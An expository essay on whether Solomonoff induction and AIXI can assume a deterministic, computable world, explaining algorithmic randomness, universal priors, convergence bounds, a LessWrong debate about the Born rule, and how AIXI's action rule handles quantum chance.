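# Can formal theories of agents assume a deterministic, computable world? The role of quantum randomness

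## What the assumption says and why quantum mechanics seems to contradict it

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are mathematical models of ideal reasoning. Ray Solomonoff published his theory of induction in 1964 as a general method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, a model of an agent that both predicts and acts. Nobody can run either model exactly, but they serve as theoretical standards for comparing real methods. Both assume that a computer program could simulate whatever produces the agent's data.

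Quantum mechanics, the physical theory of atoms and light, seems to contradict that assumption. For most measurements, it gives only the probabilities of the possible results. When physicists prepare particles in the same way and send each through the same apparatus, they get different results, and no known law predicts which particle will give which result. How serious the conflict is depends on what "a program could generate" means and on what the quantum probabilities are probabilities of.

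### Agents, environments and programs

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the model as a loop. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The environment is whatever supplies the observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to a video game, a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. The player sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller.

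In the simplest case, that function is a finite program q. A universal computer, a machine that can run any program, computes every observation and reward from q and the list of actions. An environment of this kind is called a deterministic computable environment. It can respond to the agent, as a chess program does, but the same sequence of actions always produces the same observations and rewards.

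Without the actions, only a sequence remains. A sequence is computable if some program can print as many of its digits as we want, in order. The digits of pi are computable, although they never settle into a repeating pattern. Nobody can write a program that prints tomorrow's coin flips, but a program can calculate the probability of each possible run of flips.

A measure assigns a probability to every finite string of 0s and 1s. The empty string must have probability 1, and the probability of any string must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two one-digit extensions (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). For a fair coin, every string of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a string of length n with k heads has probability 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A measure is computable if a program can calculate its values to any precision, as it can for both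 coins.

### What makes a sequence random

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, gives the example of a million zeroes, a long string that is very easy to describe. The first million digits of pi also have a small K, because a short program can calculate them. (The choice of programming language shifts K by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other.)

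A million coin flips almost certainly have no such shortcut, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n−c bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can be produced by a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. A string is called algorithmically random if no substantially shorter program produces it.

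An infinite sequence isn't necessarily random just because no finite program can print it. Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, describe a sequence made of a thousand 1s, then a thousand 0s, then a thousand random digits, with this three-part pattern repeated forever. Because of the random blocks, no finite program may be able to print the whole sequence, yet a gambler who noticed the pattern would get rich. The usual definition of randomness, due to the mathematician Per Martin-Löf, excludes such sequences by requiring a random sequence to pass every statistical test that an algorithm can specify. Two other definitions pick out exactly the same sequences. One requires that no initial stretch, however long, can be compressed by more than some fixed number of bits. The other requires that no algorithmic betting strategy can win without limit on the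 sequence.

All this concerns the sequence, not the process that produced it. A fair coin could alternate between heads and tails for an hour. Barrett and Huttegger distinguish random processes from random sequences, noting that a random process yields a random sequence with probability one but is not guaranteed to.

### Three versions of the assumption

The phrase "the world is computable" can mean three different things. These claims are easy to confuse in discussions of Solomonoff induction, so it helps to name them.

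*Computable outcomes* is the claim that a finite program determines every observation, given the agent's actions. *Computable chances* is the claim that a program determines the probabilities of the observations, given the actions. *Computable reasoning* is the claim that the agent's prediction methods are programs, whatever the world is like.

If outcomes are computable, so are their chances. As Sterkenburg points out, a computable sequence is just a computable measure that puts all its probability on one sequence. For the binary digits of pi, the measure gives probability 1 to the correct next digit every time. The converse is false. A one-line program can compute all the chances for a fair coin, but the coin's outcomes are almost certainly not computable. Programs are finite texts, so one can list them all, and therefore list all the computable sequences. The coin matches the first n digits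 of any particular sequence with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it has probability zero of following that sequence forever. Adding up these zeros for every sequence on the list gives zero, so with probability one the coin produces a sequence that no program generates.

The assumption of computable reasoning is weaker still, because it puts no condition on the environment. Sterkenburg cites a quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability limits that bind statisticians. If a coin's bias were a number that no program can calculate, the assumption of computable chances would be false of that coin, but people could still predict its flips by computable means, such as counting the heads so far.

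If the chances are instead computable, then predicting with the true probabilities is one of the computable methods. A predictor that does about as well as every computable method must therefore do about as well as someone who knows the true chances. This guarantee needs no assumption about the world, so it also covers the case where the chances are computable. "Weaker" here has to mean "assumes less about the world", since a claim about environments does not strictly entail one about agents. For example, Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI's environments are computable while AIXI is not.

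The working assumption in this literature is close to computable chances, even where the formulas look like computable outcomes. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) moves from prediction to action by replacing the principle that we predict computable sequences with the principle that we predict computable environments, which sounds like computable outcomes. Hutter writes AIXI's defining formula with deterministic programs only, but he means it for any computable environment, "deterministic or stochastic", reasoning that noisy environments are mixtures of deterministic ones. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) allows stochastic environments so long as they are semicomputable. This condition is slightly looser than computability, because a program must be able to approach each probability from below but need not be able to tell how close it has come. The probabilities form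 a semimeasure, which means they may add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI with the same class of environments.

### One photon at a mirror

A half-silvered mirror lets half of the light through and reflects the rest. If the light is faint enough, it arrives one photon at a time. With ideal equipment, and with one detector behind the mirror and another in the path of the reflected light, each photon sets off exactly one detector. We can record a 1 when the photon goes through and a 0 when it is reflected.

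Before detection, the photon's quantum state contains a number for each possible outcome, called its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel when two paths of light rejoin. Under the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, the probability of observing an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. At the half-silvered mirror, both amplitudes have size 1/√2, or about 0.707, so each outcome has probability 1/2. A mirror with a thinner coating might give amplitudes of about 0.949 and 0.316, making the probability 0.9 for going through and 0.1 for bouncing off.

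Chance enters only at measurement. Until then, the state changes by a deterministic law, so the present state determines every later state up to the measurement. Born described this in 1926, when he held that particles follow laws of probability while the probability itself spreads causally (quoted in Svozil, 2011, *Indeterminism and Randomness Through Physics*).

If the experiment is repeated with n independent photons, the fair mirror gives every possible record of the results a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The 90/10 mirror gives the record 1101 a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.0729. A short program can calculate all such probabilities as long as the amplitudes are computable, so the experiment is consistent with computable chances.

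The assumption that outcomes are computable does not hold, at least if the Born rule is exactly right. Landsman's *Randomness?* (2019) shows that an infinite run of fair quantum coin flips is algorithmically random with probability one, and therefore incomputable. The 90/10 mirror also gives an incomputable record with probability one, by the same counting argument as for the coin. Even the most likely record of n photons, in which every photon goes through, has probability 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Unlike the coin's record, the mirror's is compressible, because long runs of 1s have short descriptions. A million outcomes at 90/10 take roughly 469,000 bits to write down instead of a million. Such a record is not algorithmically random in the plain sense (mathematicians have a version of the definition adjusted for unequal odds), but still no finite program generates all of it.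 Landsman treats determinism, computability and compressibility as separate opposites of randomness, and the mirror's record is compressible without being computable.

No finite experiment, however, can refute outright the claim that outcomes are computable, because every finite record has a program that generates it, if only the program that contains the record and prints it. Someone who maintained the claim without finding a pattern would have to lengthen the program by about one bit for every photon at the fair mirror, or about half a bit at the 90/10 mirror, and would predict nothing by doing so.

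### Four readings of the measurement

*Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that physicists and philosophers of physics do not agree on what the success of quantum theory implies about the world. Of the four readings relevant here, none conflicts with computable reasoning, which does not depend on any claim about physics. Any conflict is with the other two claims.

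On the collapse reading, nothing in the photon, the mirror or the past determines which detector clicks. In John von Neumann's standard formulation, a measurement makes the state jump at random to one definite outcome, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Later theories, such as the one Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986, also build random collapse into the dynamics. Over an endless run of measurements, Computable outcomes then has probability zero of being true, but Computable chances can still be true.

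The branching reading, which goes back to Hugh Everett's 1957 work, drops the collapse, so the deterministic law always holds, even during measurements. The photon goes through in one branch and bounces off in another. A branch is a part of the quantum state that contains a record of a definite outcome and does not interfere with the other parts. After n photons, all 2ⁿ records exist, each with a physicist reading it. A program might well generate all of this, so computable outcomes could be true of the total state. It is hard to defend as a claim about what one physicist sees, because the law does not single out her branch. Barrett and Huttegger note that, in some versions of the view, her uncertainty is about her own location. She could know everything about what the world is like and still not know where in it she is, which philosophers call indexical uncertainty. Computable chances faces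 a different problem. The 90/10 mirror yields the same 2ⁿ records as the fair one, so defenders of branching have to explain why squared amplitudes should count as probabilities when every outcome occurs.

In hidden-variable theories, each outcome has a cause that the quantum state leaves out. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, the hidden variable is position. Particles always have exact positions, the quantum state guides their motion, and where a particle starts determines where it ends up. The probabilities reflect ignorance of the starting point. Bell's theorem restricts which hidden-variable theories can match quantum predictions. Such a world is deterministic, but whether it is computable depends on the initial values. An exact position has infinitely many digits, and Svozil notes that a real number picked arbitrarily from the continuum is algorithmically random with probability one. A deterministic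 process can turn those digits into a record that no finite program generates. Landsman goes further and argues that these theories match the Born rule over long runs only if something samples the initial values at random, so that "at best the source of indeterminism has been shifted". Bohm's followers reply that a deterministic theory does not have to supply the initial conditions. Either way, the assumption of computable outcomes could fail because of the starting values, but not because of the law of motion. The assumption of computable chances holds if the probability distribution over those values is computable.

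Finally, the outcomes might be pseudo-random, meaning that a short program produces them but no observer with limited computing time can tell them from coin flips. Software random-number generators are designed for the same effect, producing a long stream of digits from a short seed. Svozil stresses that nobody can be certain that a sequence labelled random does not come from an algorithm, and he reports that pi and pseudo-random generators do rather well in tests alongside physical sources. On this reading, the outcomes and their chances can both be computable, but the Born rule cannot be an exact law, since for the photon experiment it gives probability zero to every infinite record that a program could print. The rule would still be an approximation good enough to pass any test that observers had time to run.

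## How universal induction copes with random data

Solomonoff induction predicts by combining deterministic programs. A fair quantum coin flipped forever almost certainly produces a sequence that no finite program can print. Solomonoff induction still predicts the coin almost as well as someone who knows the Born rule, because its programs can keep reading random input as they run.

### The Solomonoff prior

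The definition uses a monotone machine, a computer that reads its input tape from left to right without going back and writes to its output tape from left to right without erasing. It also has ordinary working memory. A universal monotone machine can simulate every other monotone machine. The first bits of its input specify which machine to simulate, and the remaining bits are that machine's input.

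Suppose we fill the input tape with fair coin flips and let a universal machine U run. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with the string x. To calculate it, we add up the inputs that lead to x. A minimal program for x is the stretch of input that U has read at the moment it writes the last bit of x. Coin flips produce any particular program p, of length ℓ(p), with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

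M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), added up over all minimal programs p for x.

If a string x had only three minimal programs, of 5, 8 and 8 bits, M(x) would be 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/256, or about 0.039, and the 5-bit program would contribute four-fifths of it. Real strings have infinitely many minimal programs, but the prior still favours simple explanations because a short program contributes far more than a long one.

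We predict that the next digit after the data x is a 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. M is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than one.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, work out a minimum for this shortfall. Take any program for x, a string of n digits, and put in front of it an instruction to stop after n digits. The instruction takes K(n) bits to specify n, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest. At length n, then, the share of M(x) that goes missing is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). (From here on, K counts only programs that mark their own end, so that the machine can tell where a program stops and further input begins.)

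### A mixture of probability distributions

Leonid Levin built a universal prior from probabilities instead. Make a list ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on of all the semimeasures whose values a program can approach from below. Give each a positive weight wᵢ, so that the weights add up to at most one, and take the weighted sum:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

The usual weight for a semimeasure ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The list includes the fair coin, the 90/10 mirror and, as extreme cases, every computable sequence.

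No program can list only the computable measures, although that list would be more natural. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) explains that such a program would have to solve the halting problem, which means deciding for every program whether it ever finishes. But a program can list all of Levin's larger class, which includes the mixture ξ itself.

The Solomonoff prior M adds up deterministic programs, while the universal mixture ξ adds up probabilistic theories. Wood and colleagues prove that the two constructions give the same class of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty string. Every Solomonoff prior is a universal mixture, and every universal mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine.

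To get from M to a mixture, split each program in two. The leading bits, which we can call I(i), name a machine Tᵢ, and coin flips produce them with probability 2^(−ℓ(I(i))). From then on, Tᵢ runs on fresh coin flips, and its output begins with x with some probability λᵢ(x). Adding up over all the machines gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) λᵢ(x).

This is a universal mixture, because every semimeasure on Levin's list describes the output of some monotone machine fed with coin flips. The leading bits select a theory, and the rest of the input supplies the theory's randomness. For each photon at the 90/10 mirror, the machine could read its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and write a 1 if the number is below 0.9 and a 0 otherwise. It would need two flips per photon on average.

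To go the other way, we start with a mixture and write each weight as a sum of powers of two. A weight of 5/8, for example, is 1/2 + 1/8, so its machine gets a 1-bit code word and a 3-bit code word. Since the weights add up to at most one, we can choose the code words so that none is the beginning of another. A machine that reads a code word and then runs the corresponding Tᵢ will select each theory with probability equal to its weight.

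Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, points out a gap in this half of the proof. The combined machine is universal only if it can imitate every machine, but a list that contains every semimeasure might still leave out some machines. To close the gap, it is enough to pick any universal machine and substitute it for an entry on the list that has the same output probabilities.

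Sterkenburg also shows that the input doesn't have to come from a fair coin. Any computable measure gives the same class of priors, as long as it gives each infinite sequence probability zero and gives positive probability to the code words the universal machine uses for other machines. A biased coin would therefore work, but a tape whose digits a program had fixed in advance would not, because that one tape would have probability one.

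### Dominance and the convergence bound

All the terms in a mixture are positive or zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one of them. With the usual weights,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

for every string x and every measure μ on the list. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states the same inequality for M, up to a constant factor. Mathematicians call this property dominance. In terms of log loss, M never falls more than K(μ) bits plus a constant behind a predictor that knows μ. This holds for every string, however long and whatever produced it. If μ takes 100 bits to describe, the gap is at most 100 bits plus the constant after a thousand observations, and also after a billion.

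Solomonoff used dominance in 1978 to show that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities. For binary data drawn from a computable measure μ, Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives the bound as

Σₜ E[(M(0|x₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎) − μ(0|x₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1).

The left side is the squared error in the predicted probability of a 0, averaged over data drawn from μ and summed over all time steps. The O(1) constant depends on the choice of universal machine but not on μ. If observations can take more than two values and we sum the squared errors over all the values, the first term on the right becomes K(μ) ln 2.

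The factor ½ ln 2, about 0.347, comes from comparing squared error with log loss. By a standard inequality, an error of size e at one step adds at least 2e²/ln 2 bits to the expected log loss. Dominance limits the total extra loss to K(μ) bits plus a constant, so the sum of the squared errors is at most ½ ln 2 times that limit.

For a measure with a K of 100 bits, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 35, plus the constant. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to that sum, so over an endless sequence we should expect at most about 3,500 errors of 0.1 or more, again apart from the constant.

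*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) shows that greatly exceeding such a limit is very unlikely. Its measure of error is the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. If μ has weight w, the expected number of steps with a distance of at least ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε. The chance that the actual number exceeds this bound by 10/ε is at most e⁻⁵, or less than one percent.

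These bounds don't determine when the errors will occur, and they limit the differences between probabilities but not the ratios. Hutter and Muchnik describe a source that produces a 1 at step n with probability ½n⁻³, and so has about a 45 percent chance of never producing a 1. If every digit so far has been 0, M assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) to the next digit being 1, and this shrinks no faster than n⁻². Both probabilities go to zero, so their difference does too, but M overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

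### The fair coin

Consider a program that reads one bit of input, writes it to the output, and repeats this forever. Suppose the program is c bits long. For any string x of n digits, those c bits followed by x itself form a minimal program for x, of length c + n. It follows that

M(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × 2⁻ⁿ.

Someone who knows the coin is fair has a log loss of exactly n bits after n flips, and no predictor can do better on average. M's log loss is at most n + c, where c is the length of the copying program in bits. If that program takes 100 bits, M's loss is at most 1,000,100 bits on a million flips and 1,000,000,100 bits on a billion.

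The theory that the coin is fair has a short description even though the data do not. Both M and the true measure assign a tiny probability to the actual record of a million flips, but prediction depends on the ratio of M's probability to the true one, which never falls below 2^(−c).

This ratio also has an upper limit when the data are random. Levin proved that a sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense, relative to a computable measure μ, exactly when some constant C satisfies M(x) ≤ C × μ(x) for every initial stretch x. On a random sequence of fair flips, the copying program therefore always accounts for at least 2^(−c)/C of M's total weight, although other programs may also fit the data.

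### The cost of assuming determinism

Someone who believes in computable outcomes, the claim that a finite program determines every observation, might object to the random input and keep only the finite programs that print one infinite sequence without asking for more input. Let the deterministic prior S(x) be the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over those programs p whose output begins with x. S excludes the copying program, which prints nothing unless it receives further input.

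After n fair flips, at least one kind of program always fits the data: "print the following n digits, then print zeros forever". It needs n bits for the digits, K(n) bits to say how many there are, and some fixed number of bits, d, for the instructions. Therefore

S(x) ≥ 2^(−(n + K(n) + d)),

and the deterministic prior loses at most K(n) + d bits more than someone who knows that the coin is fair.

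According to Hutter, K(n) lies between log₂ n and log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n for most whole numbers. Near a million, that is between 20 and 29 bits. (The number 1,000,000 itself is simpler than most because it can be described briefly as "ten to the sixth".) Ignoring d, 29 bits over a million flips is about 0.00003 bits per flip. Converted as in the convergence bound, this means the squared errors would add up to about 10 at most. At that maximum, a typical prediction would be off by about 0.003, giving 0.497 or 0.503 instead of 0.5.

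Deterministic programs can do this well because there are so many of them. For every possible block of n digits, the prior includes a program that contains the block, and all these programs have the same weight. Before the flips, being unsure which program is right is equivalent to expecting a fair coin. The programs stop imitating a fair coin only where the blocks end, and specifying that point takes the extra K(n) bits.

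The extra loss can be much lower than K(n), because programs may also contain digits for later flips. For any N larger than n, there are 2^(N−n) blocks of N digits that begin with x. Each block has a program of weight 2^(−(N + K(N) + d)), so together they contribute 2^(−(n + K(N) + d)). The extra loss is therefore at most K(N) + d for the simplest number N that is at least as large as n. After 987,654 flips, we can use blocks of a million digits, or of some far larger round number. This bound rises more slowly than log n, log log n or any other computable function that increases without bound.

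Still, it grows without bound, and the deterministic prior does not dominate the fair-coin measure. To see why, suppose that for some fixed b > 0, S(x) were at least b × 2⁻ⁿ for every string x of every length n. The weights of all the programs add up to at most one, so some finite number m of programs carry all but at most b/2 of the total weight. At length n, these m programs print at most m different strings. The other 2ⁿ − m strings share at most b/2, so for at least one of them S(x) is at most (b/2)/(2ⁿ − m). Once 2ⁿ is larger than 2m, this is less than b × 2⁻ⁿ, which contradicts the assumption.

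The argument is shorter for infinite sequences. Wood and colleagues note that dominance implies absolute continuity, so any set with probability zero under the dominating prior also has probability zero under the measure it dominates. The deterministic prior gives probability zero to the set of sequences that no program prints, while the fair coin gives that set probability one. Therefore, with probability one, the extra loss on a run of flips eventually exceeds any finite limit, even though the extra loss per flip goes to zero.

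Assuming determinism therefore reduces predictive accuracy very little, but it limits what the predictor can learn. M can settle permanently on the short theory that the coin is fair, but the deterministic prior can't, because the shortest program that fits the data has to keep growing.

### The exchange "Born rule or universal prior?"

A discussion on the online forum LessWrong, *Born rule or universal prior?*, shows how easy it is to confuse the two priors. In the opening post, someone is about to flip a quantum coin a million times and has to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the result, given everything she has observed. The Born rule and the usual counting argument suggest about a million bits. According to the post, the universal prior implies substantially fewer, so she cannot accept both it and the Born rule.

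In the comments, the post's author defended the claim by supposing that the coin has already produced 100 million fair-looking flips. Any program that fits them must already contain the bits needed to describe them. The author argued that adding an instruction to switch to an orderly pattern takes only a few bits by comparison, so the universal prior should assign high probability to order in the next million flips.

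Several people replied that the uniform measure is very simple. It has a large weight in Levin's mixture, so Solomonoff induction will converge on it if the data look like fair coin flips. One of them added that a predictor with a lifetime of data would already have seen many processes that behave like fair coins, and probably a description of quantum mechanics too. Others argued from many-worlds physics that every sequence of results occurs in some branch, and that nearly all observers see incompressible sequences.

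Another reply to the switching argument was that a program that contains n random bits and then follows a pattern has to specify when to switch, which takes about log n extra bits. The longer the random run has lasted, the more arbitrary any particular switching point becomes. The post's author objected that K(n) bits are enough, and that K(n) can be tiny even when n is enormous. For instance, a few symbols describe 3^^^^3, a number far too large to write out. This raises the question of whether we should expect the Born rule to fail after exactly that many flips.

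The objection's estimate of the description length is correct, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Compared with the copying program, a program that switches to a fixed pattern after n flips has a weight of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. If describing 3^^^^3 takes 30 bits, the odds of a switch at that point are about one in a billion. M does assign a slightly higher probability to a change at round numbers, but K(n) goes to infinity as n grows, so the probability of a switch at n tends to zero.

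Some years later, the author raised a better version of the worry, based on the fact that convergence holds only in the limit. After a million random flips, the prior may predict that the next ten will look random too, but perhaps it still predicts a good deal of order in the next million. If so, we could flip a coin a modest number of times, search for short programs that reproduce the results, and count a failed search as evidence against the universal prior.

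One reply conceded that the convergence bound is no better after a million random flips than at the start. But dominance limits how often the prior M can wrongly favor compressible data. We can divide the flips into blocks of a million. If M gives a probability of at least one half to the next block being noticeably compressible, it gives at most one half to all other outcomes combined. A fair coin almost always produces one of those other outcomes, so M's expected log loss on that block is about one bit higher than necessary. The total extra loss is at most c bits, where c is the length of the copying program. If c is 100, we should expect M to make this mistake on no more than about 100 blocks ever, though we cannot say which ones.

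The same participant also questioned what a failed search could be evidence for. If it moves us from the universal prior towards the uniform measure, we must have given the uniform measure some probability from the start, so our real prior was a mixture of the two. That mixture is itself a universal prior, so we have only updated within it.

This led the author to withdraw the argument. The author wrote that the mistake was to picture the universal prior as "a mixture of deterministic programs printing infinite strings". A note at the top of the post now credits a comment by Wei Dai with explaining why the post is wrong.

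The author's diagnosis is correct, since the post was about the deterministic prior. But the original claim would be mostly wrong even for that prior. That prior's extra loss over the first n flips is at most K(n) + d bits, so it too can predict order in only a small number of blocks. The conflict with the Born rule comes less from which programs we allow than from forgetting that a program with a built-in record must encode where the record ends.

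### Probabilities that no program can calculate

The convergence bound assumes that the true measure is computable. The Born rule might not always give a computable measure, because an amplitude could depend on a physical constant whose digits no program can calculate. If the chance θ of a photon passing through a mirror were uncomputable for this reason, a program could still predict by counting past results, as long as θ is the same for every photon.

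One way of counting is Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2) that the next photon will go through if k of the first t have done so. Multiplying these predictions together gives any particular record of n photons, k of which went through, a probability of

1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. A program can calculate this exactly.

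Let f be the observed frequency, k/n. By Stirling's approximation, Laplace's rule loses about ½ log₂ n − ½ log₂(2πf(1−f)) bits more than the best fixed probability chosen in hindsight. Its extra loss relative to θ is no greater, because θ is also a fixed probability. For a million photons and a frequency near 0.9, the extra loss is about 10.4 bits. M dominates Laplace's rule, so it loses at most this much plus a constant for the length of the Laplace program.

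For most values of θ, no predictor can avoid an extra loss of about ½ log₂ n bits compared with one that knows θ from the start. A record of n photons determines θ to within roughly 1/√n, or about ½ log₂ n binary digits. A predictor that does not start with those digits has to learn them from the photons, which makes its early predictions less accurate.

M's total extra loss is bounded if θ is computable and keeps growing very slowly if it isn't, but the extra loss per photon goes to zero in both cases. For an uncomputable θ, the squared errors over n photons add up to at most about ¼ ln n plus a constant, or roughly 3.5 plus the constant for a million photons. The computable-chances assumption can therefore fail without much harm to prediction if the programs are missing only one fixed number. A probability that changes from photon to photon in a way no program can follow is a harder case.

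### Random sequences on which convergence fails

Solomonoff proved that M's predictions converge with probability one, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. An all-zero sequence is an exception for a fair coin, since M soon predicts zeros with near certainty while the true probability stays at one half. This sequence is not random in Martin-Löf's sense, but the theorem does not rule out exceptions that are. A standard textbook by Li and Vitányi contained an incorrect proof that M converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

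Hutter and Muchnik showed that the claim itself is false for at least some universal priors. They constructed a sequence α one digit at a time, adding a 0 at step n if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a 1 otherwise.

Saarinen (2025) shows in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* that this sequence, α, is random. Suppose M gives the first n − 1 digits a probability of at most 2^(−(n−1)). The probabilities of the two possible extensions add up to no more than that, so at least one of them is at most 2⁻ⁿ, and the rule always picks such an extension. M's probability for the first n digits therefore never exceeds the fair coin's. By Levin's criterion, α is random.

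Hutter and Muchnik then mix M in equal parts with another, specially designed semimeasure. The mixture is also universal. They prove that, along α, the predictions of either M or the mixture differ from the true probability of one half by more than some fixed amount at a fraction of the steps that does not tend to zero.

Dominance still holds along α, so the failing predictor's total log loss stays within a fixed number of bits of n. Its individual predictions never settle, but those that are too high and those that are too low cancel out in the total. A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence, and the sequence depends on the details of M. The result is therefore no reason for a physicist to distrust Solomonoff induction on photon data. It does show that a universal predictor can fail to converge on a sequence that passes every algorithmic test of randomness.

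Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some universal prior could converge on every random sequence, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still lists the question. In 2015, as Saarinen reports, Lattimore and Hutter proved that for every universal mixture there is a random sequence of fair flips on which its predictions fail to converge. The Solomonoff priors are exactly the universal mixtures, so the result applies to all of them. Saarinen extends these failures beyond the fair coin to any computable measure that keeps the probability of each next digit a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, a condition the 90/10 mirror satisfies.

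Hutter and Muchnik show that two predictors outside this class converge on every random sequence. The first is a mixture of all the computable measures, with no semimeasures in it, but no program can even approach its values from below. The second is a semimeasure they construct, which a program can approach from below but which does not dominate everything on Levin's list.

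## What theories of action assume about chance

Like a predictor, an agent has to get the probabilities right, but it also has to compare several actions, even though it will take only one and see only its results. Theories of action therefore need an account of what would happen under each choice, and they differ over whether that account should include chance.

### AIXI's rule with programs and with probabilities

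Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes AIXI's rule in two ways. The version with programs compares whole policies, where a policy is a plan that gives an action for every possible history. If a policy p meets a deterministic environment program q, only one course of events can follow, so the total reward V(p, q) from the present cycle k to the final cycle m is a definite number. AIXI finds the policy with the highest score

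Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p, q), added up over all programs q that fit the history so far,

and takes that policy's next action.

The other version uses probabilities. Write e for a percept, meaning an observation together with its reward r. Let ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) be the probability of a series of percepts given a series of actions, averaged over all the stochastic environments on Levin's list with their usual weights. The next action is then

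aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where "arg max" picks the action that makes the rest of the expression largest. Maximums and sums alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose again. Chess programs look ahead in much the same way, except that they assume the opponent's best reply where AIXI averages over possible replies.

Hutter shows that the two versions choose the same actions if the probability of a series of percepts equals the total weight of the programs that return it:

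ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), added up over the programs q that turn a₁…aₘ into e₁…eₘ.

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* extends the point to all stochastic environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This is the same equivalence of priors with actions added as inputs, and it also requires that the programs be able to keep reading random bits.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether the next photon will go through the 90/10 mirror. If the agent uses probabilities, guessing "through" has an expected reward of 0.9. If it uses programs, nine-tenths of the weight lies on inputs for which the photon goes through, so the expected reward is the same. Hutter notes that a probability distribution over environments can describe either a world that is really stochastic or a deterministic world about which we are ignorant. AIXI makes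 the same choices in both cases. Hutter calls the existence of truly stochastic processes a difficult question, and adds in a footnote that quantum indeterminacy "comes very close to it".

The agreement breaks down when environments can stop producing output. *On the Computability of AIXI* compares the formula above, taken to an endless horizon, with a recursive one that adds up rewards cycle by cycle. For example, action A might earn a reward of 1, after which the environment stops producing output forever with probability one half, while action B earns 0.6 and the environment then returns zeros forever. The formula above counts only histories that never end, so A is worth 0.5 and the agent prefers B. The recursive formula counts the reward for A in full, so the agent prefers A. The two formulas agree for proper measures, which lose no probability. They also differ in computability. Some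 program can produce a series of guesses that settles on a nearly optimal action under the recursive formula, but no program can do this in general under the endless version of the other formula.

The assumption of computable chances matters more for action than for prediction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that dominance limits the Solomonoff prior's log loss in any world, but the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. In one result, AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment comes from the Solomonoff distribution, which is nearly true by definition. In another, a variant that randomises some of its actions eventually does as well as possible in any environment that behaves like a stochastic Turing machine. Part of the difficulty is that an agent gets data only about the actions it takes. If it never uses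 the 90/10 mirror, it can predict the fair one accurately without learning what it is missing.

### Moving the chance into hidden bits

We can turn any chance process into a deterministic one on paper by extending the method that let a monotone machine imitate the 90/10 mirror. Before the agent starts, we draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each cycle. The binary digits of these numbers are the hidden bits. When the agent acts, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per possible percept, each as long as that percept's probability. The agent receives the percept whose stretch contains that cycle's u. Once all the numbers are fixed, the percepts depend only on the actions, and averaging over the draws gives back the original probabilities exactly.

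In structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, each variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. To work out what would have happened under a different action, we use the observed facts to narrow down the values of the noise terms, replace the action, and recalculate with the same noise.

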